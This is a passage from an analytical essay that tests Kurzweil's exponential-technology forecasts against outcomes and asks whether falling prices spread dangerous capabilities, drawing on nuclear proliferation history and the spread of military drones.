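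According to the column, it is unclear whether AI is the reason. Some industries that use AI have become more productive, but so have industries outside technology, and lower immigration has reduced the workforce, which may have raised output per hour. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an article by Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured the rising research effort behind Moore's law. Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and expects its capabilities to keep growing very fast, but he expects it to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term.

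Others expect a much larger effect. Elon Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. To see what would support such a forecast, the Foundation for American Innovation fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly growth since late 2020. Growth of 5 percent in a quarter of 2026 or 2027 would be within the model's normal range, so it would be little evidence of an AI effect. Growth of 10 percent would be well outside that range and, unless the economy was recovering from a crisis, would be strong evidence that the long-run trend had changed.

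## How accurate have Kurzweil's predictions been?

Price records can show whether a trend continued. Kurzweil's predictions about how people will use the technology in a particular year are a harder test of the law. Most assessments use *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

Kurzweil has scored his predictions for 2009 twice. In January 2010, after a blogger listed seven that seemed wrong, he replied that the book contained 108 and that 102 were right. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) gives his breakdown: 89 "entirely correct", 13 "essentially correct", three partially correct, two about ten years off and one wrong. By October he counted 147 predictions in the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rated 115 of them entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, and he still quotes the resulting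 figure of 86 percent (127 of 147).

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was likely to come true within a year or two, so his successes included predictions that had not yet come true. One was that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by including the printer on a person's desk, and he expected multi-core processors to make up the rest. He also used "correct" generously. He gave that grade to a prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing, and his examples included jackets with hidden pockets for gadgets.

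The science journalist John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, complained that loopholes make many of the predictions almost unfalsifiable. For example, in 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Taken literally, the prediction was wrong. If he meant that phones and other small devices would take over much of the work of computers, this was already happening, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

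### Independent assessments

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised the first large independent assessment. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes how he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers graded as many as they could on a five-point scale, and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 assessors, 24 of whom graded every statement.

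| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 (531 grades) | Predictions for 2019 (3,078 grades) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | about 50% |

The volunteers found 42 percent of the 2009 predictions at least weakly true, about half of Kurzweil's own figure. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that a separate group, recruited through a site called Youtopia, rated 30 percent at least weakly true and 57 percent at least weakly false, though this group did not grade the statements in random order.

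The 2019 assessors agreed moderately well. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the standard deviation of their grades for a statement averaged 0.97, where 0 would mean they all agreed and 2 would mean half chose each extreme. They were unanimous on only five statements, all graded false. In these, Kurzweil predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, that such projections could fool people about whether someone was physically present, that fully convincing virtual touch would be widely available, that it would be popular for medical examinations and sex, and that people would often prefer virtual sex even with a human partner nearby.

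The programmer Dan Luu (2022) graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 percent. Including some borderline cases made it 7 of 62. Luu graded each prediction as written, so both parts of a two-part prediction had to be true. For example, Kurzweil expected neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection) to be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this as wrong, although the part about neural networks was one of Kurzweil's better forecasts. This strict rule helps prevent vague predictions from being counted as correct, but it also lowers the score of a forecaster who adds detail.

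Luu also objects to Armstrong's percentages because they are shares of all the grades, and volunteers could skip statements. This matters much more for the statements about 2009, where the nine volunteers supplied only about a third of the possible grades, than for those about 2019, where the assessors supplied 86 percent. Luu prefers to average the grades for each statement, which leaves only 3 of the 105 statements about 2019 with an average close enough to 1 to count as true. False statements far outnumber true ones on either method, but averaging also cuts the share that count as false from about a half to 30 percent, because a few dissenting grades pull a statement's average towards the middle.

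### Hardware, software and habits

The predictions fall roughly into three types: what hardware can do, what software can do, and what the public will choose to use.

| Type | Prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $1,000 buys a trillion calculations per second | 2009 | Correct, at theoretical peak speed |
| Hardware | The top supercomputer performs 20 quadrillion operations per second | 2009 | About three years late |
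| Hardware | Carbon nanotubes replace silicon as the main material for computing | 2019 | Wrong |
| Software | People commonly use phones that translate speech | 2009 | First popular apps appeared that year |
| Software | Neural networks are in wide use | 2019 | Correct |
| Public use | People create most text by speaking | 2009 | Wrong |
| Public use | Paper books and documents are almost obsolete | 2019 | Wrong |

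Kurzweil was most accurate about the general performance of hardware and less accurate about which technologies would deliver it. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, however, thought his software predictions were much better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition, live captions and usable machine translation had all arrived by about 2019, and the commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extending the software trends of the time. Self-driving cars are a clear exception. When Fortune (2017) asked Kurzweil for a failed prediction, he named self-driving cars by 2009. He had also expected that by 2019 it would be illegal to drive on highways without a computer's help.

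Kurzweil has also applied the law outside computing, to life expectancy, and those forecasts have been too optimistic. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year and would be adding more than a year within ten years. Luu points out that the actual annual gain at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, about 18 years later than he first predicted.

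### Was the price wrong, or the use?

Some of the errors come from expecting the price of computing to fall faster than it has. Kurzweil predicted that $4,000, in 1999 dollars, would buy the computing capacity of a human brain by 2019. At the recent rate of improvement, it will do so between about 2028 and 2032, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. His supercomputer prediction was also too early, but when performance grows exponentially at a fast rate, even a large shortfall can mean a delay of only a few years. The fastest machine in 2010 reached only about an eighth of the speed he had forecast for 2009, a gap of three doublings, and IBM's Sequoia closed it in 2012.

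Computers were fast and cheap enough for people to give up typing and paper books, but many still preferred the old way. Kurzweil also predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote by 2019. The assessors could judge this false for 2019, but it came true in many countries a few months later because of the pandemic, although the technology had hardly changed.

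Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality failed partly because convincing touch requires equipment that presses on the skin, and that equipment has improved much more slowly than processors.

Another futurist, Patrick Dixon, made the same kind of mistake. According to Luu, he forecast the falling cost of telephone lines roughly correctly and concluded that households would have many of them, but people bought mobile phones instead. A forecaster can get a price right and still be wrong about who will use the technology and for what, which weakens any argument that goes directly from a falling price to a more widespread capability.

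### How difficult were the predictions?

Whether 42 percent is a good score depends on how difficult the predictions were. Nobody has measured how difficult Kurzweil's predictions were in 1999, and hindsight makes this hard to judge now. Armstrong and colleagues consider the score impressive because many of the predictions were specific. One of their examples is that people would combine idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers. This prediction is less impressive than it sounds, because the volunteer project distributed.net had been doing this since 1997.

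IEEE Spectrum makes a similar point about Kurzweil's most celebrated success, his 1990 forecast that ordinary people would use computer networks for information and communication. By 1987, the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and message strangers. Kurzweil still deserves some credit, because Minitel's popularity in France did not guarantee a worldwide network.

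Comparisons with other forecasters are rough, but Kurzweil's 7 percent under Luu's strict grading is ordinary for a futurist. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and Dixon 10 percent under the same grading. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, but most of these were for only five to ten years ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, largely by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Kurzweil's prediction that there would be no global economic collapse by 2019 was similarly safe, and is one of his few successes on Luu's list.

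Counting each prediction separately also overstates how much evidence there is. The five statements that every assessor rejected all depended on virtual reality becoming convincing and popular, so they amount to little more than one failed forecast. If Kurzweil had written less about virtual reality, his score would have been higher. The assessors were volunteers, many of them from LessWrong, and some may not have known about obscure products that would have counted in his favour.

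All these scores are for Kurzweil's own predictions, so they can't fully separate the law's accuracy from his skill in applying it. Armstrong and colleagues treat the 2009 results as support for Kurzweil's model of continuing exponential trends in computing, but recommend trusting the model more than his judgement, because his self-assessment suggests that he doesn't learn much from his mistakes. That is a reasonable reading of the 2009 results, but the worse results for 2019 weaken it, particularly since the doubling time of computing had stopped shrinking by then.

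### Right but early?

Kurzweil's best defence is that he predicted the direction of technology correctly and only got the dates wrong. Some readers of the assessments think his 1999 predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If so, his predictions may consistently be about ten years early, and most of those for 2019 should come true by 2029. Alternatively, change may take twice as long as he expects, which would move that date to 2039.

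This would still be useful foresight, because someone who knew in 1999 that machines would one day translate speech and recognise faces was better informed than someone who thought it impossible. But most of the predictions stay true once they come true, so almost any optimist's score will rise if the judges wait long enough. A rising score is therefore weak evidence for exponential growth in particular.

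The dates also matter because the law is supposed to predict when technologies will arrive. Kurzweil says he began studying trends because inventors usually fail through bad timing. An inventor who planned a 2009 product around his prediction of self-driving cars would have launched it too early.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's most important forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, still has three years to run. He has a bet on it with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, with $20,000 at stake. In a film that Kurzweil made, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would win the bet in that case, but argues that his own view of the future would be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by centuries. This is a fair comparison of the two views, but accepting it would also mean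 excusing a missed forecast.

Whether Kurzweil turns out to be right depends on the test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI model at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, participants took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Under the much stricter rules of the bet, three judges each question every candidate for two hours.

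He also forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2029, but his definitions vary. On Science Friday, he described it as a computer that can do basically anything a human can. On a TWiT podcast, he said it must match experts in every field at once. In an interview quoted by ZME Science, he said that AGI can do everything any human can do, but better, and that it will arrive at the same time as human-level AI. But he also said that for a few years after 2029, AI might not surpass the best people at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. If so, AI will not meet the third definition by 2029.

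Other forecasters' dates depend just as much on the definition. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus forecast August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on school mathematics and language puzzles, and learn a video game. It forecast October 2032 for the first "general AI system", which must also pass a two-hour Turing test and be able to assemble a complicated model car. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a still more demanding definition: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its experts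 are substantially underestimating progress.

Computing price-performance has fallen well behind the curve Kurzweil predicted, and AI developers have compensated partly by spending far more on each model. If his 2029 date for AGI proves right, it will not be because computing followed that curve. Still, his date has held up better than the main alternative he remembers. In an interview reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that several hundred AI experts met at Stanford in 2000 to discuss his forecast, and that about 80 percent agreed AGI would come but thought it would take a hundred years. If his account is accurate, even AGI in 2050 would be closer to his date than to theirs.

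## When does a falling price put a technology in more hands?

Like many of Kurzweil's failed forecasts, the warning that cheap technology will empower small groups depends on more than the price.

The best-known version of the warning came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who became alarmed after talking to Kurzweil in 1998. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that practical barriers had kept twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction out of most people's reach. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to require large-scale programmes. Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would remove these barriers, allowing individuals and small groups to do enormous damage with knowledge alone, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

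Joy worried about these technologies for two other reasons. Engineered organisms and nanoscale robots could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. And companies were developing them for profit, while governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. But his timetable for nanotechnology was too fast. He thought the breakthrough needed for molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything from individual molecules, was quite likely within twenty years, and it still hasn't happened.

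The British astronomer Martin Rees makes a similar contrast in *The world in 2050 and beyond* (2014). He says that it is hard to make a hydrogen bomb in secret, but that millions of people will one day be able to misuse biotechnology, as they can already misuse computers. In *Existential Risks*, he points out that cyber attacks don't need large special-purpose facilities. Shortly before his book *Our Final Century* came out in 2003, Times Higher Education passed on a report that he expected ordinary individuals to have power comparable to that of nuclear-armed states within 20 to 25 years. That period ends in about 2028, and no individual has shown such power so far.

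*The Future of Violence* (2015), by the legal scholars Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum, treats the same development as a problem for government. It describes a world in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere. People accept limits on their liberty partly because the state protects them in return, and the state may no longer be able to do so. Wittes and Blum also claim that technologies of attack are spreading at an accelerating rate, which ought to show up in data. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that he has yet to see anyone produce a data series with such a trend, whether for guns, germs or computer hacking.

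### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a few common materials. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom knows of no evidence that a non-state group has ever had one.

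He then asks what governments could have done in the world of "easy nukes". Keeping the discovery secret would eventually fail, because other physicists would make the same discovery. Banning the materials would be almost impossible, because they would be in every home. Even his optimistic version ends with abandoned cities and constant surveillance, and he concludes we were lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make.

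Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

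The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. In one of Bostrom's examples, five semi-skilled people need a year to build a single small nuclear device. This would make well-funded terrorists much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead produce a biological agent that kills billions after one release, only one team would have to succeed. A weapon that is extremely easy to make threatens civilisation even if each attack does only moderate damage, because there will be many attacks.

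The number of people with a capability matters so much to Bostrom's argument because he assumes that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. If one person in a million would use a weapon that could do this, a thousand people able to build it would probably include no one who would use it, while a hundred million would include about a hundred.

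In his example, however, nuclear weapons become easy to make because a single discovery makes the expensive ingredient unnecessary, not because of an exponential trend. The danger he describes could therefore arise even if Kurzweil's law were false, and a steadily falling price would not necessarily lead to it.

### Counting the people who can pay

A simple model connects a falling price to the number of actors who can afford a capability. The model and its figures are only illustrations. Suppose the number of actors with a budget above c is

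N = Kc^(−α)

where K is a constant and α measures how quickly the number falls as the budget rises. If the price falls exponentially at rate r, so that c = c₀e^(−rt), then

N = N₀e^(αrt).

The number able to pay grows exponentially at the rate αr, until everyone who could qualify does.

The formula for N is a power law, which roughly describes how wealth is distributed among the rich. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) estimates α at about 1.3 for a list of the richest Norwegians, with no trend between 2011 and 2025. *Evidence for Power-law tail of the Wealth Distribution in India* gives lower values for the richest Indians, 0.81 in 2002 and 0.92 in 2004. Halving the price doubles the number of people who can pay when α is 1, multiplies it by about 2.5 when α is 1.3, and multiplies it by about 1.75 when α is 0.81. People would not spend their whole fortune on one purchase, but α would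 be the same if everyone were willing to spend the same fraction.

The power law typically holds only for the wealthiest 5 to 10 percent of people. Further down, the number able to pay grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because most of the population can already afford the price. The model also places states, companies and individuals in a single distribution that nobody has measured. It is most useful for showing how price affects access when everything else stays the same.

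### A component that stays expensive

As with coal-fired electricity, a component that doesn't get cheaper can keep the total price high. Suppose a capability costs $1 million, of which $900,000 halves every two years and $100,000 stays fixed. After ten years the first part has halved five times and costs about $28,000, so the total is about $128,000. The price has fallen by a factor of 7.8, but it would have fallen by a factor of 32 if all of it had halved every two years.

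The table shows what this does to access if 100 actors can pay at the start and α is 1.3.

| Year | Price if all of it halves every two years | Actors able to pay | Price if $100,000 stays fixed | Actors able to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | 100 | $1,000,000 | 100 |
| 4 | $250,000 | 610 | $325,000 | 430 |
| 10 | $31,000 | 9,100 | $128,000 | 1,400 |
| 20 | $1,000 | 820,000 | $101,000 | 2,000 |

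The difference is modest after four years but very large after twenty. With the fixed component, the number of actors levels off at about 2,000. The figure of 820,000 is probably too high, because it depends on the power law holding at a price of only $1,000. But even a tenth of it would be about forty times the number in the last column.

If the slow component's cost halved every ten years instead of staying fixed, the whole capability would cost about $78,000 after ten years and $26,000 after twenty. By then the slow component would make up nearly all the cost, so the total would fall at almost the same rate. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model, in which changing one component can affect the cost of others. In that model too, the slowest-improving component determines how fast the whole technology improves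 in the long run.

Engineers have a strong incentive to design around an expensive component, and sometimes they succeed. In the example, a discovery in year 20 that made the fixed component unnecessary would immediately cut the price from $101,000 to $1,000. The number of actors able to pay would jump from 2,000 to hundreds of thousands, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier prices. This is a milder form of Bostrom's easy nukes. A slow component is therefore a dependable barrier only if there are good reasons to think nobody can replace it.

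### What money can't readily buy

Being able to pay is not enough if a capability also requires things that are hard to buy. One of these is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by practice or from experienced colleagues. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using only written instructions. The successful ones had all been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser.

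This is a problem for Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough, because the knowledge that spreads most easily is the kind that people can publish and copy. But the need for skill can also shrink. Photographers once needed practice to judge exposure, and now the camera does it for them. Whether cheaper tools spread a capability therefore depends partly on how much skill they still require.

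Restricted materials are another barrier. Even a rich person can't buy plutonium on the open market, because governments control access to nearly all of it. Cheaper production wouldn't change that unless people could also make the material themselves without being noticed.

Secrecy is a barrier both because governments keep some information secret and because people who plan to do harm must hide their own work. A criminal group usually can't advertise for staff or ask its suppliers for help when something goes wrong, as a legitimate company can, so it may have to pay much more than the market price for the same result, or go without.

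Large projects also need organisation. Hanson's post quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who compared weapons using an index of theoretical lethality. He found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equal in lethality per dollar, but that heavier weapons needed large support teams. Large teams are also harder to keep secret. If each recruit has a 10 percent chance of informing the police, a team of five (the leader and four recruits) has a 66 percent chance of staying secret, while a team of fifty has a 0.6 percent chance. A technology that cuts the necessary team from fifty people to five could matter more than one that cuts the price tenfold.

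These requirements can delay the spread of a capability or stop it. Suppose only one in a thousand of the actors who can pay also has the necessary skill, materials and organisation. If this share stays constant, the number of capable actors still grows at the rate αr. With α at 1.3 and the price halving every two years, the requirements delay the spread by about 15 years.

The share is unlikely to stay constant. Organisations with a lot of money usually have skilled staff too, so as the price falls, each new group of buyers is less likely to have the other things it needs. If only 500 groups in the world have the skill, no more than 500 can have the capability, however cheap it becomes. But better training or easier tools can raise the share, and access will then grow faster than it would from the fall in price alone.

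### Where is the ceiling?

Even people who could use a new technology don't all adopt it at once. Forecasters often describe adoption with a logistic curve, in which the number of users N grows according to

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/M).

Here M is the ceiling and g is the growth rate at the start. While N is a small fraction of M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. When N is 1.5 percent of M, the growth rate is 98.5 percent of g, and when N is 15 percent of M, it is 85 percent of g.

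Solar power is an example of how hard it is to find the ceiling from early data. *How Fast Is The Energy Transition Going?* (Rob Carlson, Planetary Technologies, 2025) compares the world's installed solar capacity with several logistic curves. At the end of 2024, capacity was about 15 percent of a 10-terawatt ceiling or about 1.5 percent of a 100-terawatt one, and the historical data fit both. Exponential growth should end soon if the lower ceiling is right, but last at least another ten years if the higher one is.

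The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same growth rate today. In Carlson's scenarios, installation peaks at 620 gigawatts a year in 2030 under the lower ceiling and at 6 terawatts a year in 2040 under the higher one. The peak rate on a logistic curve is gM/4, where M is the ceiling and g is the initial growth rate, so g is about 0.25 a year in both cases. At the end of 2024, capacity should have been growing by about 24 percent a year on the lower curve and 28 percent on the higher, a difference small enough to be hidden by normal year-to-year variation.

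Growth in 2023 and 2024 was faster than even the higher curve implies, and Carlson thinks a slowdown would be surprising because solar power is so cheap. But this is a judgement about the market, since the curve alone can't show whether growth will slow. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extended trends into the future, and also note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve.

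The same uncertainty applies to a dangerous capability. If the number of people who have it doubles every year from 10 to 1,000, those 1,000 might be 15 percent of everyone who will ever have it, or a tiny fraction. Finding out which requires knowing what limits the number, such as skill or access to materials.

### How long do technologies take to arrive?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies spread faster. Later studies with more technologies found similar averages of 42 years in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* and 41 years in *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper that added recent digital and energy technologies.

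These averages cover two centuries, so they don't show how much the lags have shortened. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) picks out two of the longest, a mean of 130 years for spindles and 110 years for ships, which the study dates to 1779 and 1788. Computers and mobile phones reached most countries much sooner after their invention. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from comparing different kinds of technology, but the fall in lags is large and supports the view that inventions now cross borders faster than they used to.

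Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. According to *How do new technologies diffuse*, developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), citing earlier work by Comin and Mestieri, reports that the time between a technology's invention and its wide use within a country may have increased.

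Price and income only partly explain how widely a technology spreads. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that use of a typical technology varies about five times as much across countries as income per person does. The countries that lead in one technology also tend to lead in others, which suggests that general advantages such as education, infrastructure and institutions matter a great deal. They also found that the logistic curve no longer fits once the data include how much people use a technology as well as how many have it.

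The shorter lags are worrying because, for many dangerous capabilities, the first arrival matters more than widespread use, since a group may need to succeed only once. But the first user in a country is often a government, a university or a large company, so a technology can reach every country long before it reaches small groups. Like the price records, the studies leave out technologies that failed early. And governments usually wanted railways, telephones and computers to spread, but they have often tried hard to stop weapons from spreading.

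## Did earlier weapons spread as forecast?

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes an earlier forecast of faster spread, that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by 1964. There were five nuclear powers in 1964, six in 1970 (counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal) and seven in 1975, and there are nine today.

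Kennedy's figures describe exponential growth. Going from four nuclear-armed countries to ten in seven years, or to twenty in twelve, means doubling about every five years. At that rate, every country in the world would have had the bomb by the early 1990s. The number of countries that have it has slightly more than doubled in 63 years.

Kennedy's forecast was also a warning. He said it would happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating limits on nuclear tests, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban less than five months later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1970. A warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts, so the low count doesn't prove that Kennedy misjudged the technology.

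### Why there are only nine

Cost used to be a serious barrier to enriching uranium, the step that makes it usable in a bomb. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes figures from the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp. America's wartime enrichment effort used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, with a newer machine called the gas centrifuge, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that could supply one bomb a year. In 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

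The wartime enrichment plants cost about $1 billion, or roughly $13 billion in 2014 dollars. A small plant at $20 million costs about 650 times less, so the price halved every seven or eight years over seventy years. Much of the fall comes from comparing a small plant with several huge ones, and a weapons programme needs far more than enrichment. Still, almost any state could afford $20 million, and only five more countries have nuclear weapons now than in 1963.

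Skill is harder to acquire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that bomb design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the weapons would in a sense be "uninvented" if the designers retired without successors. They gave examples in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The physicists of the Manhattan Project, America's wartime bomb programme, at first expected the design work to be easy, but it eventually required several thousand staff. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, but Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although British scientists had worked on the original.

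This is further evidence against Joy's idea that knowledge alone would be enough. But it explains delays of a few years, whereas Kennedy's forecast was wrong by decades. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so lack of skill explains only part of its delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

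The historian Michael Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail in its early stages. He also gives an example of equipment replacing skill. A standard technique for copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it. The delays of the 1940s may therefore overstate the difficulty today.

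Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says he studied 21 centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and concluded that the technical barrier had gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme remained difficult, he says, and Libya and possibly Iraq were too badly organised to do it.

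In *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), Kemp counts at least twenty countries that have built or acquired centrifuge technology, at least eleven of which have no nuclear weapons. Kennedy's range of 15 to 25 was therefore reasonable for the number of countries that would get an important part of the capability, though he expected it too soon. He was much further off about how many would build the bomb.

Kemp attributes the gap to restraint. Countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build a bomb. Most states value their trade and security ties more than a bomb, many have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some seem satisfied to know that they could build one if they had to. South Korea and Taiwan support this explanation, since both began weapons programmes and gave them up under pressure from the United States, which protected them.

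Kemp disagrees with MacKenzie and Spinardi less than it seems, because he studied how states make fissile material and they studied how designers turn it into a weapon. His claim about "nearly all states" is an extrapolation, since most poor countries have never tried to develop centrifuges. But his explanation of why there are nine nuclear powers and not twenty depends only on the countries that did develop them, and his evidence about those countries is strong.

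The effect of export controls is harder to judge. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) partly attribute the slow spread of nuclear weapons to export controls and international inspections. Kemp argues that current controls would not have stopped the programmes he studied, though he accepts that they add to the difficulties of a badly organised state. The treaty's effect is also hard to measure, because the countries most willing to sign it were often those that didn't want a bomb.

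Sastry and colleagues note that there has never been a case of nuclear terrorism. Alliances and treaties do not restrain terrorist groups, so the difficulty of building a weapon is the better explanation. A group would have to hide a few dozen engineers from the police for years, while a state can protect them.

### Drones

Some of the best-argued forecasts underestimated how widely drones would spread. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli examined three types of military drone in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016) and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. Manufacturers needed laboratories, test sites and experience that they could not easily borrow from other industries, and armies needed trained people, communications and bases. They concluded in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (2016) that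 drones were unlikely to promote wars between countries or redistribute military power.

*Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown*, published in The Diplomat in 2016, argued that more than 80 countries already had drones, but that most of these drones were poor. According to the article, Turkey had still not built an equivalent of the Predator, an American drone then about twenty years old. The article also argued that wars between states fought with drones were not viable then or in the near future, and that armed groups had no need of sophisticated drones because mortars and car bombs were much more cost-effective.

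Several of these claims have not held up. Within months Turkey was striking targets with its own Bayraktar TB2, which is smaller than the Predator but does much of the same work. Azerbaijan used TB2s and Israeli drones to help defeat Armenia in 2020, and more than 30 countries have now bought the TB2. According to E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment*, American sales restrictions at first confined armed drones to the United States and Israel. The restrictions mattered much less once China and Turkey were selling their own drones.

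Armed groups adopted drones too. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, flew one over Israel in 2004 with Iranian help. In October 2016 the Islamic State killed two Kurdish fighters in Iraq with a booby-trapped drone, and within months it was dropping grenades from hobby drones over Mosul. Car bombs still killed far more people there, so Gilli and Gilli were partly right about cost-effectiveness at the time. The Houthis in Yemen have used larger drones against Saudi Arabia, Israel and merchant ships, but they depend heavily on Iran for designs and parts.

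The prices below are approximate, and estimates for the Shahed vary widely.

| Drone | Price | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | $30 million | The United States and its allies |
| Bayraktar TB2 | $5 million | More than 30 states |
| Shahed-136 and Russian versions | $20,000 to $200,000 | Iran, Russia, the Houthis |
| First-person-view drone | $400 to $600 | Ukraine, Russia, armed groups |

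The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers it through a video headset, usually into the target. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million of them that year for more than 110 billion hryvnias, or roughly $600 each. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones never reached their targets. If 70 percent fail, Ukraine spends about $2,000 for each one that arrives, which is still very little for a chance of disabling a tank.

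Both sides also use long-range drones in large numbers. Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine in one night in September 2025. In June 2025 Iran launched about 1,000 at Israel over twelve days, and Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of them. Gilli and Gilli had stressed that drones were vulnerable to air defences, and this was still largely true against a rich country with good defences.

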